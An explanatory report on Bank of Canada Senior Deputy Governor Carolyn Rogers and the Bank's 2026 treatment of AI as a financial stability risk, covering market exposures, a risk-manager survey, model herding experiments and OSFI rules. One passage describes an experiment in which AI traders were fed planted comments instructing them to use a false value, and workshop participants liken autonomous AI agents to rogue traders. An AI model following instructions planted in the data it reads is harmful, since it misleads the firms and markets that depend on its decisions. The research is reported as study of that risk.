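# Carolyn Rogers on AI adoption by financial institutions as a financial stability risk

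## Rogers, the Bank of Canada and the oversight of financial stability

Carolyn Rogers is the Senior Deputy Governor of the Bank of Canada, the country's central bank, second in rank to Governor Tiff Macklem. Part of her job is to explain to the public how sound the Canadian financial system is and what might threaten it. That explanation has included artificial intelligence (AI) since May 2026, when the Bank's annual report on financial stability set out risks related to geopolitics, AI and global government debt, according to Lord's *BoC sees financial system resilience despite global turbulence* (2026).

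Financial institutions have many uses for AI, including answering customers, checking that staff follow the rules and judging whether borrowers will repay. If a tool does one of these jobs badly, the bank that bought it loses money, which is mainly a matter for that bank, its shareholders and its supervisor. A central bank has the wider concern that one failure, or the use of similar tools by many firms at once, might cause trouble that spreads to institutions that did nothing wrong, and then to the households and employers who depend on them for credit.

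### Rogers's career

Rogers came to central banking from regulation. According to her official biography, the Bank of Canada's *Carolyn Rogers*, she was born in Winnipeg, is a chartered professional accountant, and worked for several credit union organizations and a major bank, and as chief financial officer and chief executive of a private company, before entering public service. From 2010 to 2016 she headed the Financial Institutions Commission, British Columbia's financial regulator, and for part of that time chaired the national council of insurance regulators. She then moved to the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), the federal supervisor of banks and insurers. As assistant superintendent until 2019, she was responsible for policy, including the rules on capital, the shareholders' money that a bank must hold against losses.

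She then became Secretary General of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors from many countries agree on common standards for banks. She joined the Bank of Canada as Senior Deputy Governor on December 15, 2021, for a seven-year term ending in December 2028.

Rogers remains senior deputy governor. The Bank of Canada (2026) announced on November 16, 2026 that Governor Macklem would not seek a second term and would leave when his first expires on June 2, 2027. The same day, The Canadian Press' *Who will be the next Bank of Canada governor?* (2026) listed Rogers as a possible successor but cautioned that the Bank's second-in-command has missed out on the top job before. On October 1, Rogers had given a speech on housing, Rogers's *Canada's housing affordability dilemma* (2026), and on October 28 she had appeared beside Macklem at the Bank of Canada's *Press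 Conference* (2026) on monetary policy.

### What the Bank can and cannot require

Canada divides the oversight of finance between several bodies, and the division matters a good deal for AI. The Bank of Canada (2025) states in a public explainer that it does not "regulate or oversee financial institutions" and that this is OSFI's responsibility. The Bank looks at the system as a whole. It publishes research, lends to institutions in an emergency and oversees the central systems through which payments and securities trades settle. OSFI checks whether each bank, insurer and federally regulated pension plan is in good financial condition and meets its requirements. CDIC, the federal deposit insurer, lists OSFI's tools in *Financial safety net*: guidelines on matters such as capital and liquidity, notices to the industry, powers to intervene, and a capital reserve for large banks called the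 domestic stability buffer.

When interest rates rose after March 2022, for example, the Bank analysed which mortgage borrowers might struggle and what their defaults would mean for lenders. OSFI acted on the lenders by issuing stricter guidance on mortgages whose balance grows because the payments no longer cover the interest, and by raising the domestic stability buffer to 3.5% in June 2023.

If a large bank decides to let an AI model approve loans, it is up to OSFI, not the Bank of Canada, to forbid the model, order tests of it, require the lender to line up a second supplier, or demand extra capital in case the model is wrong. The central bank can ask the lender's risk managers what they are doing, publish an analysis, press its concerns with other authorities, and issue public warnings such as Rogers's remarks. It can also lend if the lender runs short of cash. That power is large but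 less relevant here, because a loan gives the lender time without fixing a faulty model or a hacked system.

Payments are the exception, because the Bank supervises payment service providers, the firms that let businesses accept cards and other forms of payment. Carmichael (2026), in *Macklem steels the Bank of Canada for a more shock-prone world*, notes that people easily forget the Bank is now a regulator, and that the government has also given it the tasks of regulating stablecoins (digital tokens that track the value of an ordinary currency) and implementing open banking, which lets customers share their account data with other firms. The Bank would deal with an AI failure in this area as the supervisor. The Financial Stability Report does not assess these firms, though, because the Bank covers them in separate annual reports.

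### How a shock works through a vulnerability

A financial stability risk is a danger that trouble will spread through the financial system and harm the wider economy. In analysing these risks, the Bank of Canada distinguishes shocks, which are events that set off trouble, such as a pandemic or a sudden tariff, from vulnerabilities, which are existing weaknesses that make the effects worse. The distinction became central to the Bank's method with its *Financial System Review* (2014), which defined a vulnerability as "a pre-existing condition that could amplify and propagate shocks" through the system.

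When prices fall or a firm does badly, the rest of the financial system usually carries on. The Bank of Canada's *Framework for assessing financial stability* lists heavy borrowing and the mispricing of risk among the conditions that change this, especially at a very large institution or in a market that everyone relies on for funding. Stress can then pass directly from one firm to another because one owes the other money. It can also pass indirectly between firms that have no dealings with each other, because they hold the same assets, run similar businesses, manage risk in similar ways or lose the public's confidence together.

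The market for US government bonds in March 2020 is an example that doesn't involve AI. Hedge funds had found that a bond future, a contract to buy or sell a bond later at a set price, sometimes cost slightly more than the bond. A fund could buy the bond, sell the future and wait for the two prices to meet. The gain on each bond was tiny, so funds borrowed to make the trade worthwhile, often for only a few days at a time, with the bonds as security. A fund with $2 million of its own money and $98 million of borrowed money would lose half its capital if the gap between the two prices moved against it by 1% of the position. It might then have to sell at once to satisfy its lenders.

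The pandemic was the shock that forced many funds to undo the same trade at once. According to the Bank of Canada's *Financial Stability Report* for 2024, their sales helped to cripple what is normally the most liquid bond market in the world. The vulnerability was the funds' borrowing, since funds that had used only their own money could have waited instead of selling.

Rogers herself reasoned this way in the opening statement that the Bank of Canada published with its May 2025 report. She noted that hedge funds had become large buyers of Canadian government bonds, which had kept the government's borrowing costs lower and made the bonds easier to trade. But the funds had bought with borrowed money, and she said that if the trade war with the United States brought a bigger burst of volatility, they might rush to sell and strain markets well beyond their own.

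Four more terms recur in the discussion of AI, and each has its own place in this scheme.

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed systems, processes or people, or from outside events such as cyber attacks. A bank whose payment software stops working for a day has suffered an operational loss even if all its borrowers are repaying their loans.

Model risk is the risk of loss from a model that is badly designed, misused or too opaque to check. Banks faced this risk before AI because they have long used statistical models to set prices and estimate defaults, but it is harder to manage when nobody can explain a model's answers.

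Third-party concentration means that many financial firms rely on the same few outside suppliers, such as AI developers and cloud companies. This shared reliance is a vulnerability even before a shock, such as a supplier's failure, occurs. A bank may have chosen its supplier sensibly without knowing how many of its competitors made the same choice.

Herding occurs when many firms act the same way at the same time, for example because they use similar models or data. It can happen without AI, as it did among hedge funds in March 2020.

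### AI in the Bank's publications before 2026

The Bank of Canada has considered technology in its thinking about financial stability for years, though usually as a secondary concern. The further vulnerabilities in its *Financial System Review* (2019) included cyber incidents that could spread across the system and the fast-changing business of financial technology firms.

In May 2024 the Bank renamed this annual publication the Financial Stability Report. Macklem, presenting it with Rogers, said in a statement published by the Bank that the new name made the report's purpose clear. According to the report, the Bank wanted to pay more attention to the links between sectors and to what firms were doing to protect themselves. Its work on the structure and efficiency of the financial system would continue to appear on the Financial System Hub, a separate part of its website.

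The split between the report and the Hub affected where a subject like AI would appear. The report concentrates on risks that rise and fall with the economy, such as household debt and asset prices. Macklem said that operational and structural risks, such as cyber attacks and climate change, would typically go on the Hub and would enter the report "when major developments arise".

The 2024 report does not mention AI. Its two key risks were the ability of households and businesses to service their debts and the stretched prices of some financial assets. The trade war dominated the Bank of Canada's *Financial Stability Report* for 2025, and neither its key takeaways nor the opening statement by Macklem and Rogers mentioned AI. The Governor had spoken in some detail about the dangers of AI in finance between the two editions, but the report had been designed to leave out most such subjects.

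Macklem did so on September 20, 2024, at a conference in Toronto on the economics of AI, held by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. His *Artificial intelligence, the economy and central banking* (2024) is mostly about productivity, jobs and prices, and is cautious about both optimistic and pessimistic predictions. "Be wary of anyone who claims to know where AI will take us," he said. Only two short paragraphs cover finance, and they begin with the benefits. Banks were investing in AI to serve customers, comply with rules and assess credit and liquidity risk, which Macklem said should in principle make the financial system more efficient and more stable.

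He then described what he called pitfalls. Operational risks could become concentrated in a few outside service providers, and an event at one of them could spread quickly. AI could become worse at predicting without warning, and its output could be invented, biased or discriminatory. AI also makes everything move faster, which could worsen runs and herding when markets are volatile.

The Bank had publicly raised third-party concentration, model risk and herding by the autumn of 2024, about twenty months before the 2026 report, but in little detail. Macklem gave no figures on how many Canadian banks shared a supplier and no case in which a model had failed, and he presented the points as possibilities to explore through scenarios. He attributed herding only to speed. He did not argue that firms with similar models would reach similar decisions, a separate mechanism that would operate even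 in a slow market. Because the speech was the Governor's, it is evidence of what the Bank's leadership had in mind but not of how Rogers would have described the risks.

By then the Bank was also using AI itself. Macklem told the conference that Bank staff used it to forecast inflation and the demand for bank notes, to track sentiment in parts of the economy, and to clean and verify regulatory data. He mentioned safeguards to keep staff "appropriately skeptical" of its output.

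OSFI, which does have power over the banks, was also acting on AI risks. In 2022 it and the Global Risk Institute, a Toronto research body, hosted a forum on AI in finance. In December 2023 OSFI and the federal consumer agency sent institutions a voluntary questionnaire, according to their joint report on AI uses and risks. In the autumn of 2024 OSFI announced that it would strengthen its existing guidelines to reduce AI-related risks, issue an updated guideline on model risk in the summer of 2025, and collect data on outside suppliers to learn how much the whole system depended on them. The data collection addressed the gap in Macklem's argument, since nobody can judge third-party concentration by looking at one bank at a time.

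On October 29, 2025, the two institutions, the Department of Finance and the Global Risk Institute hosted a workshop on AI and financial stability, the third in a series. OSFI's *FIFAI II*, the final report on the series, opens with a notice that its content comes from individual speakers and participants and does not necessarily reflect the views of the Bank of Canada or the other authorities. A warning in the report therefore cannot be assumed to be the Bank's view, though it may well be sound.

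## What Rogers and the 2026 Financial Stability Report said about AI

The Bank of Canada published that year's Financial Stability Report on May 28, 2026. Macklem normally presents the report, but he was away on an urgent personal matter, as Mukherjee and Ljunggren reported in *Bank of Canada says financial system is solid, but vulnerabilities have grown*. Rogers presented it in his place, alongside Deputy Governor Toni Gravelle.

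### Rogers's statement

Rogers spent three sentences of her opening statement on AI, after longer passages on US tariffs and the war in the Middle East. She said new risks were emerging, "particularly from artificial intelligence". She said AI should raise productivity and growth over time, but it was causing concern about disruption in some sectors and about overinvestment. She added that it might also increase "the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber attacks".

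Disruption means AI takes customers away from established companies, whose shares and debt then lose value. Overinvestment means companies spend more on data centres and chips than they will earn back. Rogers did not explain either idea or estimate how likely any of the three dangers was. She had just cautioned that the report was "not about what we expect will happen".

Reporters at the press conference asked about bond yields, share prices, mortgage renewals, insolvencies and the trade agreement with the United States, but none of them mentioned AI, according to the transcript, *Bank of Canada says financial system remains resilient amid global uncertainty*. The closest question was whether a fall in the stock market was a matter of when rather than if. The speaker, whom the transcript does not name but who was probably Rogers, answered that high prices reflected partly fundamentals and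 partly "exuberance". The remark was about the market as a whole, not AI shares in particular.

### One of three key risks

The Bank of Canada's *Financial Stability Report 2026* (2026) gives AI more prominence, listing it with global trade and geopolitical risk as one of three key risks to the financial system. The Bank wrote that a wide range of AI-related risks were intensifying and would need close monitoring, but it did not say which of the three key risks was the most serious.

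Rogers did not repeat the Bank's ranking in her statement. When a reporter asked how the risks had changed since 2025, she called them broadly stable and named hedge funds' use of borrowed money in government bond markets as the one area of somewhat greater risk, according to yourkenora.ca's *Bank of Canada flags rising risks in new stability report*.

AI fits both of the Bank's categories, shocks and vulnerabilities. The sudden discovery that an AI tool can replace a popular product is a shock, while the debts and high share prices that have built up around AI are vulnerabilities because they would make a shock worse.

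### How AI could cause losses in markets

Shares in some software companies had already fallen in the months before the report because investors feared that AI would disrupt the companies' business. A company that sells bookkeeping software by subscription, for instance, is worth less if its customers can soon have an AI model do their bookkeeping.

According to the Bank of Canada, the extra interest that investors demanded on loans to heavily indebted software companies then rose substantially, and investors withdrew money from private credit funds that had lent to the sector. Private credit, which is privately negotiated lending by firms other than banks, has grown quickly around the world and has not yet been through a serious downturn.

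Private credit could spread losses because outsiders can see little of it. The loans rarely trade, so nobody can check their value against a market price, and the company, the fund that lent to it and the fund's investors may all have borrowed. People who cannot tell which funds hold the bad loans may withdraw from all the funds. Macklem had told senators on May 6 that some individual investors were just discovering limits on how fast they could get their money back, according to the Standing Senate Committee on Banking, Commerce and the Economy's *Evidence* (2026).

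Banks lend to private credit funds, but the funds' investors absorb losses first, and their money typically makes up 65% to 80% of a fund's assets. If a fund holds $100 million in loans and has borrowed $35 million from a bank, the loans must lose $65 million before the bank loses anything. The Bank of Canada worried that markets might punish a bank that merely looked exposed. It judged the direct danger to Canada limited because most private credit lending happens elsewhere, and Canadian pension funds and life insurers tend to lend directly to businesses they can examine. A global retreat by investors could still make borrowing more expensive in Canada.

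Building AI infrastructure creates a separate danger. The largest US technology firms invested roughly US$200 billion in AI in 2024 and US$400 billion in 2025, according to *AI is knocking*, a speech by Bank of Canada Deputy Governor Michelle Alexopoulos. They increasingly borrow to pay for this investment. Technology companies accounted for over 18% of the bonds that financially sound US companies issued in the first months of 2026, the highest share in at least 16 years. Investors were accepting unusually little extra interest for the risk of lending to companies instead of governments. The Bank warned that if even a few of these firms earned less than investors expected, the prices of AI-related shares and debt could fall sharply.

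Such a fall would hurt many people who never chose to invest in AI, because every pension plan that tracks a stock index shares the index's losses. The information technology sector's share of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, was nearly as big as at the peak of the dot-com bubble in 2000. If other shares don't move, a 30% drop in technology shares lowers an index by 3% when technology makes up a tenth of its value, and by 10% when technology makes up a third.

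The software loans would go bad if AI tools turn out to be very capable, because software companies would lose customers, while the data-centre debts would go bad if the tools earn less than investors hope. Macklem raised the second possibility with the senators, noting that the railways and the internet each transformed the economy but also produced a bubble. The Bank of England also warned in November 2026 that interconnected AI borrowing and contracts could amplify financial stress, according to NetNewsLedger's *Bank of England warns AI financing ties could amplify financial stress* (2026).

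### Financial firms' own use of AI

All these losses could occur even if no Canadian bank used AI. But finance is ahead of most of the economy in adopting it. More than 30% of Canadian finance and insurance firms were using AI in 2025, compared with about 12% of Canadian businesses overall, according to *AI is coming for Canadian jobs*, the mortgage trade publication MPA's account of Alexopoulos's speech.

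The Bank wrote almost nothing in the report about the risks of that use. It discussed neither model risk nor AI-driven herding, and it mentioned third-party concentration only as something that would make a cyber attack worse. Its warning that AI could cause disruption as adoption spreads referred to adoption across the economy. OSFI addressed the subject more directly in October 2026, when it described how the most advanced AI can worsen institutions' cyber, technology, third-party and reputational risks, according to The Canadian Press' *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system* (2026).

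The Bank ranked AI as a whole among its three key risks, and apart from cyber attacks it was mainly concerned about the danger to companies in which banks and funds have money at stake. One likely reason for this focus is that the Bank decided in 2024 to keep most operational and structural subjects out of the report. The report is therefore not evidence that the Bank ranked AI adoption by financial institutions among the three risks.

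### Why the Bank worries about several problems at once

Rogers said that expensive shares and corporate debt, rising government debt, hedge funds' use of borrowed money to buy that government debt, and other vulnerabilities "look manageable" individually. She did not say that AI itself was manageable. She was concerned that a more volatile world made it more likely that one shock, or several together, would trigger a number of these vulnerabilities at once, and that they would then reinforce each other.

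The Bank described in the report how that might happen. A fall in AI shares is one possible start, although the Bank did not single it out:

1. Investors lose confidence, and the prices of shares and corporate bonds drop.
2. Funds that bought with borrowed money receive margin calls, which are demands for more cash or security because the assets they pledged have lost value. Other funds face customers who want their money back.
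3. The funds sell whatever they can sell quickly, including government bonds.
4. If enough of them sell together, government bonds fall too. That causes new losses and new margin calls, and the selling feeds on itself.

The last step is the most dangerous because banks and funds use government bonds as security for short-term loans and as a benchmark for pricing other debt. According to the report, hedge funds buy over 40% of the Canadian government bonds sold at auction, and asset managers, which include hedge funds and pension funds, owe around $300 billion in repo (short-term borrowing against securities). That is roughly double the amount five years earlier. Government bonds also used to gain value when shares fell, which reduced losses for anyone who held both, but lately the two have tended to move together.

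The start of the war in the Middle East was a mild test for markets. Some hedge funds quickly cut their borrowing and sold government bonds, and trading became difficult for short periods before returning to normal. The episode supports both parts of the Bank's argument, because it showed that the mechanism is real and that one shock did not set off the whole sequence.

Macklem described to the senators a similar risk that did start with AI. He said falling share prices "by themselves" do not usually threaten financial stability, but private credit is heavily invested in AI. If a correction in AI caused bad loans and slowed the economy, lenders might pull back and deepen the recession. Rogers was sitting next to Macklem and left that question to him.

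### How much the banks could absorb

The Bank's main evidence of resilience is capital. Between January and March 2026, the common equity Tier 1 ratio of Canada's large banks averaged 13.7%, about 2 percentage points higher than before the pandemic. The ratio compares the shareholders' money that can absorb losses immediately with the bank's assets, counting riskier assets more heavily. The banks' supervisor, OSFI, expected a ratio of 11.5%, including its domestic stability buffer, according to Wealth Professional's *Is Canada's AI boom just feeding the usual suspects?*. The average bank's ratio could therefore fall by about 2.2 percentage points before the bank would have to discuss its plans with OSFI.

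Banks had also set aside more money for loans that might fail. These provisions were about 30% larger relative to total lending than three years earlier.

The Bank then tested the large banks against a severe hypothetical scenario. Oil stays at about US$100 a barrel for at least three years, and financial markets come under stress comparable to past crises. Unemployment rises to around 10%, house prices fall by about 25% and the economy shrinks by about 1%. Loan losses slightly exceed 1% of all loans, more than in the 2008–09 financial crisis, but the banks cover them from provisions and earnings without using up regulatory capital.

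That is good evidence that they could survive a bad recession, including one that began with a collapse in AI investment. It is weaker evidence about the cascade that worried Rogers, because the Bank did not model a spiral of forced selling, which it acknowledged could make the outcome worse. The test also did not include an AI shock, and neither capital nor an emergency loan can repair a faulty model or a hacked system.

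The speaker at the press conference, again probably Rogers, acknowledged the limits of such exercises. A stress test strains the system with an event that seems unlikely and very damaging, but the speaker had found, in a career that included regulation, that the worst shocks were those nobody had imagined and so had not planned for.

### Rogers's case for adopting AI

In the months before the report, Rogers had spoken about AI mostly as something Canada needed more of. She spoke at a University of Toronto conference on February 12, 2026, where she said, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of Canada Deputy Governor Says Economy Needs Small Business AI*, that wider use of AI by small and medium-sized businesses could raise the country's productivity. Balakrishnan (2026) reported on the event the next day in *BoC's Carolyn Rogers is worried that large firms are reaping all the AI benefits*.

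Rogers said that if all the gains from AI go to big companies, those companies have no incentive to pass them on as lower prices or higher wages and will "just reap the profits". She doubted that surveys of AI use reveal much, since a firm that answers yes may only mean that its staff have ChatGPT on their computers. She saw "FOMO", the fear of missing out, among investors in AI. But she thought Canada would fall too far behind if it waited for indisputable proof of the benefits, and she called for "a leap of faith". According to MPA's *Bank of Canada warns AI boom could leave smaller firms behind*, she also acknowledged that the transition could be disruptive and that entry-level jobs already appear to be changing.

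Rogers (2026) was more even-handed in *An anchor of stability in uncertain times*, a speech she gave in Brandon, Manitoba, on March 26. She said AI could bring "tremendous productivity gains" and described farmers who use it to decide what to plant and to spot crop disease early. She then listed what people feared: lost jobs, more expensive energy, more inequality and more power for a few technology firms. She also mentioned concerns about model errors and automated decisions that lead to misinformation or fraud. The level of disruption, she said, would depend a good deal on whether firms, workers and regulators could keep pace.

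Rogers mentioned model errors, which is close to what this report calls model risk, but she was repeating a general public worry and did not connect it to banks. The speech does not show that she thinks AI lending models endanger the financial system.

At the Senate on May 6, a senator asked whether the speed of AI's progress called for an emergency response. After Macklem answered, Rogers said that Canada's opportunity lay in helping small businesses use AI, since the United States was far ahead in building it. She said big companies were working out how to use it, but even the Bank of Canada, with 2,500 employees, had found the skills and hiring "a big lift". She wondered how small firms would cope. She added that the benefits would matter even more if AI reduced employment.

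None of this was a call for banks to adopt AI faster. Rogers (2025) noted in *Productivity's competitive edge* that Canada's six largest banks hold about 93% of banking assets, so they are the kind of large firm she expected to manage without help.

### Her view of bank regulation

That speech, which Rogers gave in Toronto on October 9, 2025, was about competition in banking and did not mention AI. She did say that rapid innovation can outpace regulatory safeguards and expose consumers to fraud. Near the end she urged Canada to "resist the urge to add protections", by which she meant measures that shelter domestic businesses from competition, not new safety rules.

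At the Senate hearing, Rogers was asked whether easier capital rules would get more loans to small businesses. She replied that, as a former bank regulator, she became nervous when people used regulation to pursue anything except "safety and soundness", which had to be its first objective. Capital requirements exist to absorb losses, not to steer lending. She thought it was fair to ask whether the rules struck the right balance with innovation and competition, but that using them to drive competition went too far.

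Rogers was not talking about AI, so applying her principle to it is an inference. The principle suggests that a supervisor should not relax a bank's requirements to speed up its use of AI, however much the economy might gain, and should judge an AI lending model by whether it could endanger the bank. It does not specify how much danger is acceptable. In the October speech, Rogers said that calls to reconsider the balance between stability and growth were reasonable, and noted that the head of OSFI saw room for a little more risk in the system, especially in the requirements for new banks.

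## Model errors, herding and shared suppliers in the Bank's 2026 survey

The Financial Stability Report said little about the risks of financial firms' own use of AI, but the Bank had asked firms about them earlier in the year, in a set of questions on AI in its annual Financial System Survey. The survey is for senior risk managers at banks, credit unions, broker-dealers, pension funds and investment fund managers. According to the Bank of Canada, 54 of them completed the 2026 edition between February 23 and March 13.

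The respondents were describing their own organizations, and the sample was so small that one person's answer moves a result by about two percentage points. The Bank uses their views as a benchmark for its own analysis, but they are not the views of the Bank or of Rogers. She has mentioned two of the same risks. She told her audience in Brandon that people worry about model errors, and on May 28 she warned about cyber attacks. Her published speeches and testimony on AI do not discuss herding or the suppliers that banks share.

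### How the firms use AI

Nearly all respondents said their organizations used AI, most to a limited or moderate extent. Rogers doubted that a firm saying it uses AI reveals much, and the survey's details partly support her. The most common uses were gathering and analysing information and supporting internal operations, for example by pulling figures from financial documents or summarizing news. Some of the tools were chatbot subscriptions, though firms had also built their own.

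Respondents said AI helped them do existing tasks faster. They did not let it replace human judgment or fully automate critical decisions, because a mistake could cost them money, bring lawsuits or damage their reputation. Many had not measured all the benefits, and a few said the cost of data, testing and oversight made the return unclear.

Survey respondents planned to use AI more over the next two years. Fund managers and pension funds often mentioned market research, risk models for their investments and closer monitoring of exposures. Banks, broker-dealers and credit unions intended to use it across all their business functions, including risk management and stress testing. These plans matter more for stability than current uses such as summarizing news, because a bad stress test can leave a bank short of capital.

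The obstacles respondents named may slow this down. Difficulty fitting AI into existing systems and workflows was the most common, cited by 58%, while 56% cited a lack of skills, a difference of about one respondent. Fewer cited data security and privacy (33%) or high costs (31%).

### The risks they named

Respondents most often named poor or biased data, cyber security and privacy, and models that are wrong or that nobody can explain as risks to their own operations. They also cited a lack of robust backup plans for AI system failures. Many said their governance and skills were not yet mature enough to manage these risks, and that AI was changing faster than industry standards.

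When asked about the whole financial system, respondents generally saw AI more as a "risk amplifier" that could make existing weaknesses worse than as a separate danger. They worried about shared mistakes if institutions use similar models, dependence on a few AI and cloud providers, and outages. Cyber attacks and fraud were also a frequent concern, although the survey closed before Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April. Some respondents listed AI among the possible shocks, but they meant its effect on jobs and the economy.

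### How a model can misprice risk

Suppose a lender trains an AI model on loans from years of low unemployment. In those years people mostly changed jobs for better pay, so the model treats frequent job changes as a good sign and the lender charges those borrowers less interest. Then a recession begins, and people change jobs because they have lost their old ones. The lender discovers that it has charged too little on thousands of loans.

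A loan officer using a simple scorecard could have seen the points for job changes and questioned them, but an opaque model produces a score without a reason that anyone can check. Its early results look excellent because borrowers take time to default, so the lender may rely on it more and make more of the same loans. The model did not cause the recession, but the lender enters it with more bad loans and less income to cover them, which is what respondents meant by an amplifier.

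Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person can spot the AI's errors. A credit committee that reads an AI summary of a company's accounts still makes the decision, but if the summary omits a debt, the committee will probably miss it too. The line between assisting and deciding is hard to draw. *AI Infrastructure and Data Centre Risks for Canadian Financial Institutions* (Collins, 2026), a study for the Global Risk Institute, quotes OSFI as reporting that institutions use AI for pricing, underwriting, trading and credit decisions. That is compatible with the survey if people review the output, but the protection then depends on how well they review it.

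### How similar models turn one mistake into many

A lender that misprices loans can lose its good customers to competitors. But if all lenders use the same model, they misprice the same loans and cut back lending together when the losses appear.

In an example with invented numbers, ten lenders each face a 5% chance of a serious model error in a given year. They may use ten unrelated models, two unrelated models shared by five lenders each, or a single model.

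| Arrangement | Expected number of failures | At least one lender fails | At least five fail | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate models | 0.5 | 40% | about 1 in 16,000 | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| Two models, five lenders each | 0.5 | 9.75% | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| One shared model | 0.5 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The expected number of failures is the same in every row, so a supervisor who examined each lender separately would see no difference. With a single model, more years pass without any failure (95% against 60%), but in one year in twenty all ten lenders fail together. Adding a second model makes the loss of all ten much rarer but nearly doubles the chance of losing at least half, so a little diversification is not always an improvement.

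Real lenders fall somewhere between these cases. They may start from the same AI model but add their own data, limits and checks. How much these additions make their mistakes differ is an empirical question.

In markets, similar models can also lead funds to sell the same asset. If several funds use AI to read the news, one headline could lead all their models to recommend selling the same bond. The price would then drop, and the models could treat the drop as more bad news and recommend selling more. Each fund may have acted sensibly on what it knew. Funds that borrowed to buy the bond may also face the margin calls that worried the Bank in May.

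### How one outage reaches many firms

According to Collins, the AI systems of Canadian financial institutions run overwhelmingly on the cloud services of a few American companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control about two-thirds of the global cloud market. A bank can depend on one of them without having chosen it. It might buy fraud detection from one firm and a customer service chatbot from another, and later find that both run in the same data centres.

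When that cloud service fails, the bank's fraud checks stop, and it must either hold its customers' payments or let them through unchecked. Other banks face the same choice at the same time, and businesses expecting the money cannot pay their own bills. The harm comes from how many firms lose their models at once and how long it takes to restore them, even if the models were all accurate.

Staff could once have taken over by hand, but Collins argues that firms have built AI so deeply into core operations that manual work increasingly cannot replace it. Backup generators can keep a data centre running for hours, but a major power failure might last days or weeks. An attacker could also cause such an outage.

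Over 50 experts discussed this problem at the October 2025 workshop that the Bank co-hosted. According to OSFI, participants called the concentration of AI suppliers a significant threat. They noted that most of these suppliers operate outside financial regulation, so authorities have little information about how likely one is to fail. They did not think requiring banks to use several suppliers would be a simple solution, because there are few to choose from and switching is hard.

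In a poll that allowed two answers, 44% of participants named autonomous AI that influences markets as a significant contributor to systemic risk, while 32% named third-party concentration, or reliance on the same few suppliers, and 22% named the lack of a human in the loop. Participants compared AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to rogue traders. Many also thought that adopting AI too slowly was dangerous, since firms need it against fraud and cyber attacks.

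Some workshop participants said that existing controls make herding across the system less likely, and Canadian institutions have developed their own trading models, which should make their decisions less alike.

### Do AI agents herd more than people?

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, tested whether AI agents imitate one another. They repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals traded an asset that would be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader had a private hint that was right 70% of the time and could also see what earlier traders had done. Hansen and Lee gave similar instructions to four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. They counted a decision as herding only if it ignored the hint and followed the crowd, which is narrower than firms acting alike.

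The models herded less than the professionals in results that Hansen and Lee (2026) presented at a conference in June. When everyone knew there was news about the asset, the models acted on their own hints in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. When the dealer setting the price did not know whether there was any news, the models did so in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%. The models never herded in either version, while the professionals herded in about 5% of decisions in one and 6% in the other.

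That restraint was partly a mistake. In one round, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold and the price was 62. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only its own hint, valuing the asset at 70 if the hint was good and 30 if it was bad. But most of the earlier traders had hints too, so their purchases were strong evidence that the asset was worth more. The correct values were 96 and 83, so buying was right with either hint.

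Hansen and Lee then told the models how to maximize profit. Herding rose from zero to 47% of decisions, and the average payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. This result is more worrying because a firm that pays for an AI trader will want the profitable version. The models were also less logical than they first appeared. When green stood for bad news and red for good, a quarter of their decisions were plain errors.

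The experiment does not settle whether similar models make similar decisions, a question Hansen and Lee expressly left to others. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) offers some evidence. In its simulated markets, AI traders produced fewer bubbles and kept prices closer to an asset's true value than people usually do, but their final results also varied less.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured the similarity directly by asking seven models what they would trade in 64 invented market situations. Buying because the price is below the true value is useful, so they removed that part of each answer and compared the rest. The more capable two models were, the more alike the rest of their answers were. Whether the models came from the same company made no significant difference, which suggests that buying from several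 suppliers would not solve the problem. The evidence is thin, since seven models yield only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them.

A formula in the paper shows why adding more traders does not help. If each trader's remainder has variance σ² and the average correlation between traders is ρ, the variance of the average over N traders is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N.

The second term shrinks as N grows because unrelated quirks cancel out, but the first term does not shrink. In the experiment, the first term was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model, so even a very large number of such models would have removed only about half of the variation.

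Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for one asset. When the AI traders had accurate information, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as the AI traders' share of the market grew. Then every trader received the same eight comments asserting that the stated value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with traders who bought and sold at random. But the comments also told the traders to use the lower value, so the test measured both how they judged the market and whether they followed planted instructions, and real traders can look for a second source.

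These experiments give more reason to worry about AI agents reacting similarly to the same information than about them imitating each other. But the experiments all used simplified markets, and many of the models tested are now old. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (October 2026) reported that no experiment had tested whether AI agents follow the crowd more when markets are under stress.

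Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described much the same mechanism in Milan on November 16, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he said that traders who rely on a few AI models trained on overlapping data could react to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated data could then disrupt markets more widely. He also warned that AI agents might detect signs of strain at a bank and move customers' deposits automatically, leaving the bank less time to respond. Participants in the Canadian workshop had raised a similar concern about agents that manage companies' cash.

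Barr was more specific than Rogers has been about financial firms' own use of AI, but he agreed with the Canadian respondents that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. Concern had still grown in the United States, where some 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's November stability report cited AI as a salient risk, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). Their concerns were cyber attacks, AI financing and a fall in share prices, so the figure does not measure fear of herding.

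### OSFI's rules on models and suppliers

OSFI's main rule on model risk is Guideline E-23. OSFI published the final version on September 11, 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027, according to Blakes' *OSFI releases final Guideline E-23 for model risk management and AI use*. Institutions will have to identify their models and manage the risks of each. The definition of a model expressly includes AI, and OSFI deliberately kept it broad even though some firms asked for a narrower one.

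OSFI published the draft in November 2023, almost three and a half years before the rule will take effect. That delay gives some support to the respondents who feared that AI adoption would outpace regulation. A 2017 guideline covers only deposit-taking institutions.

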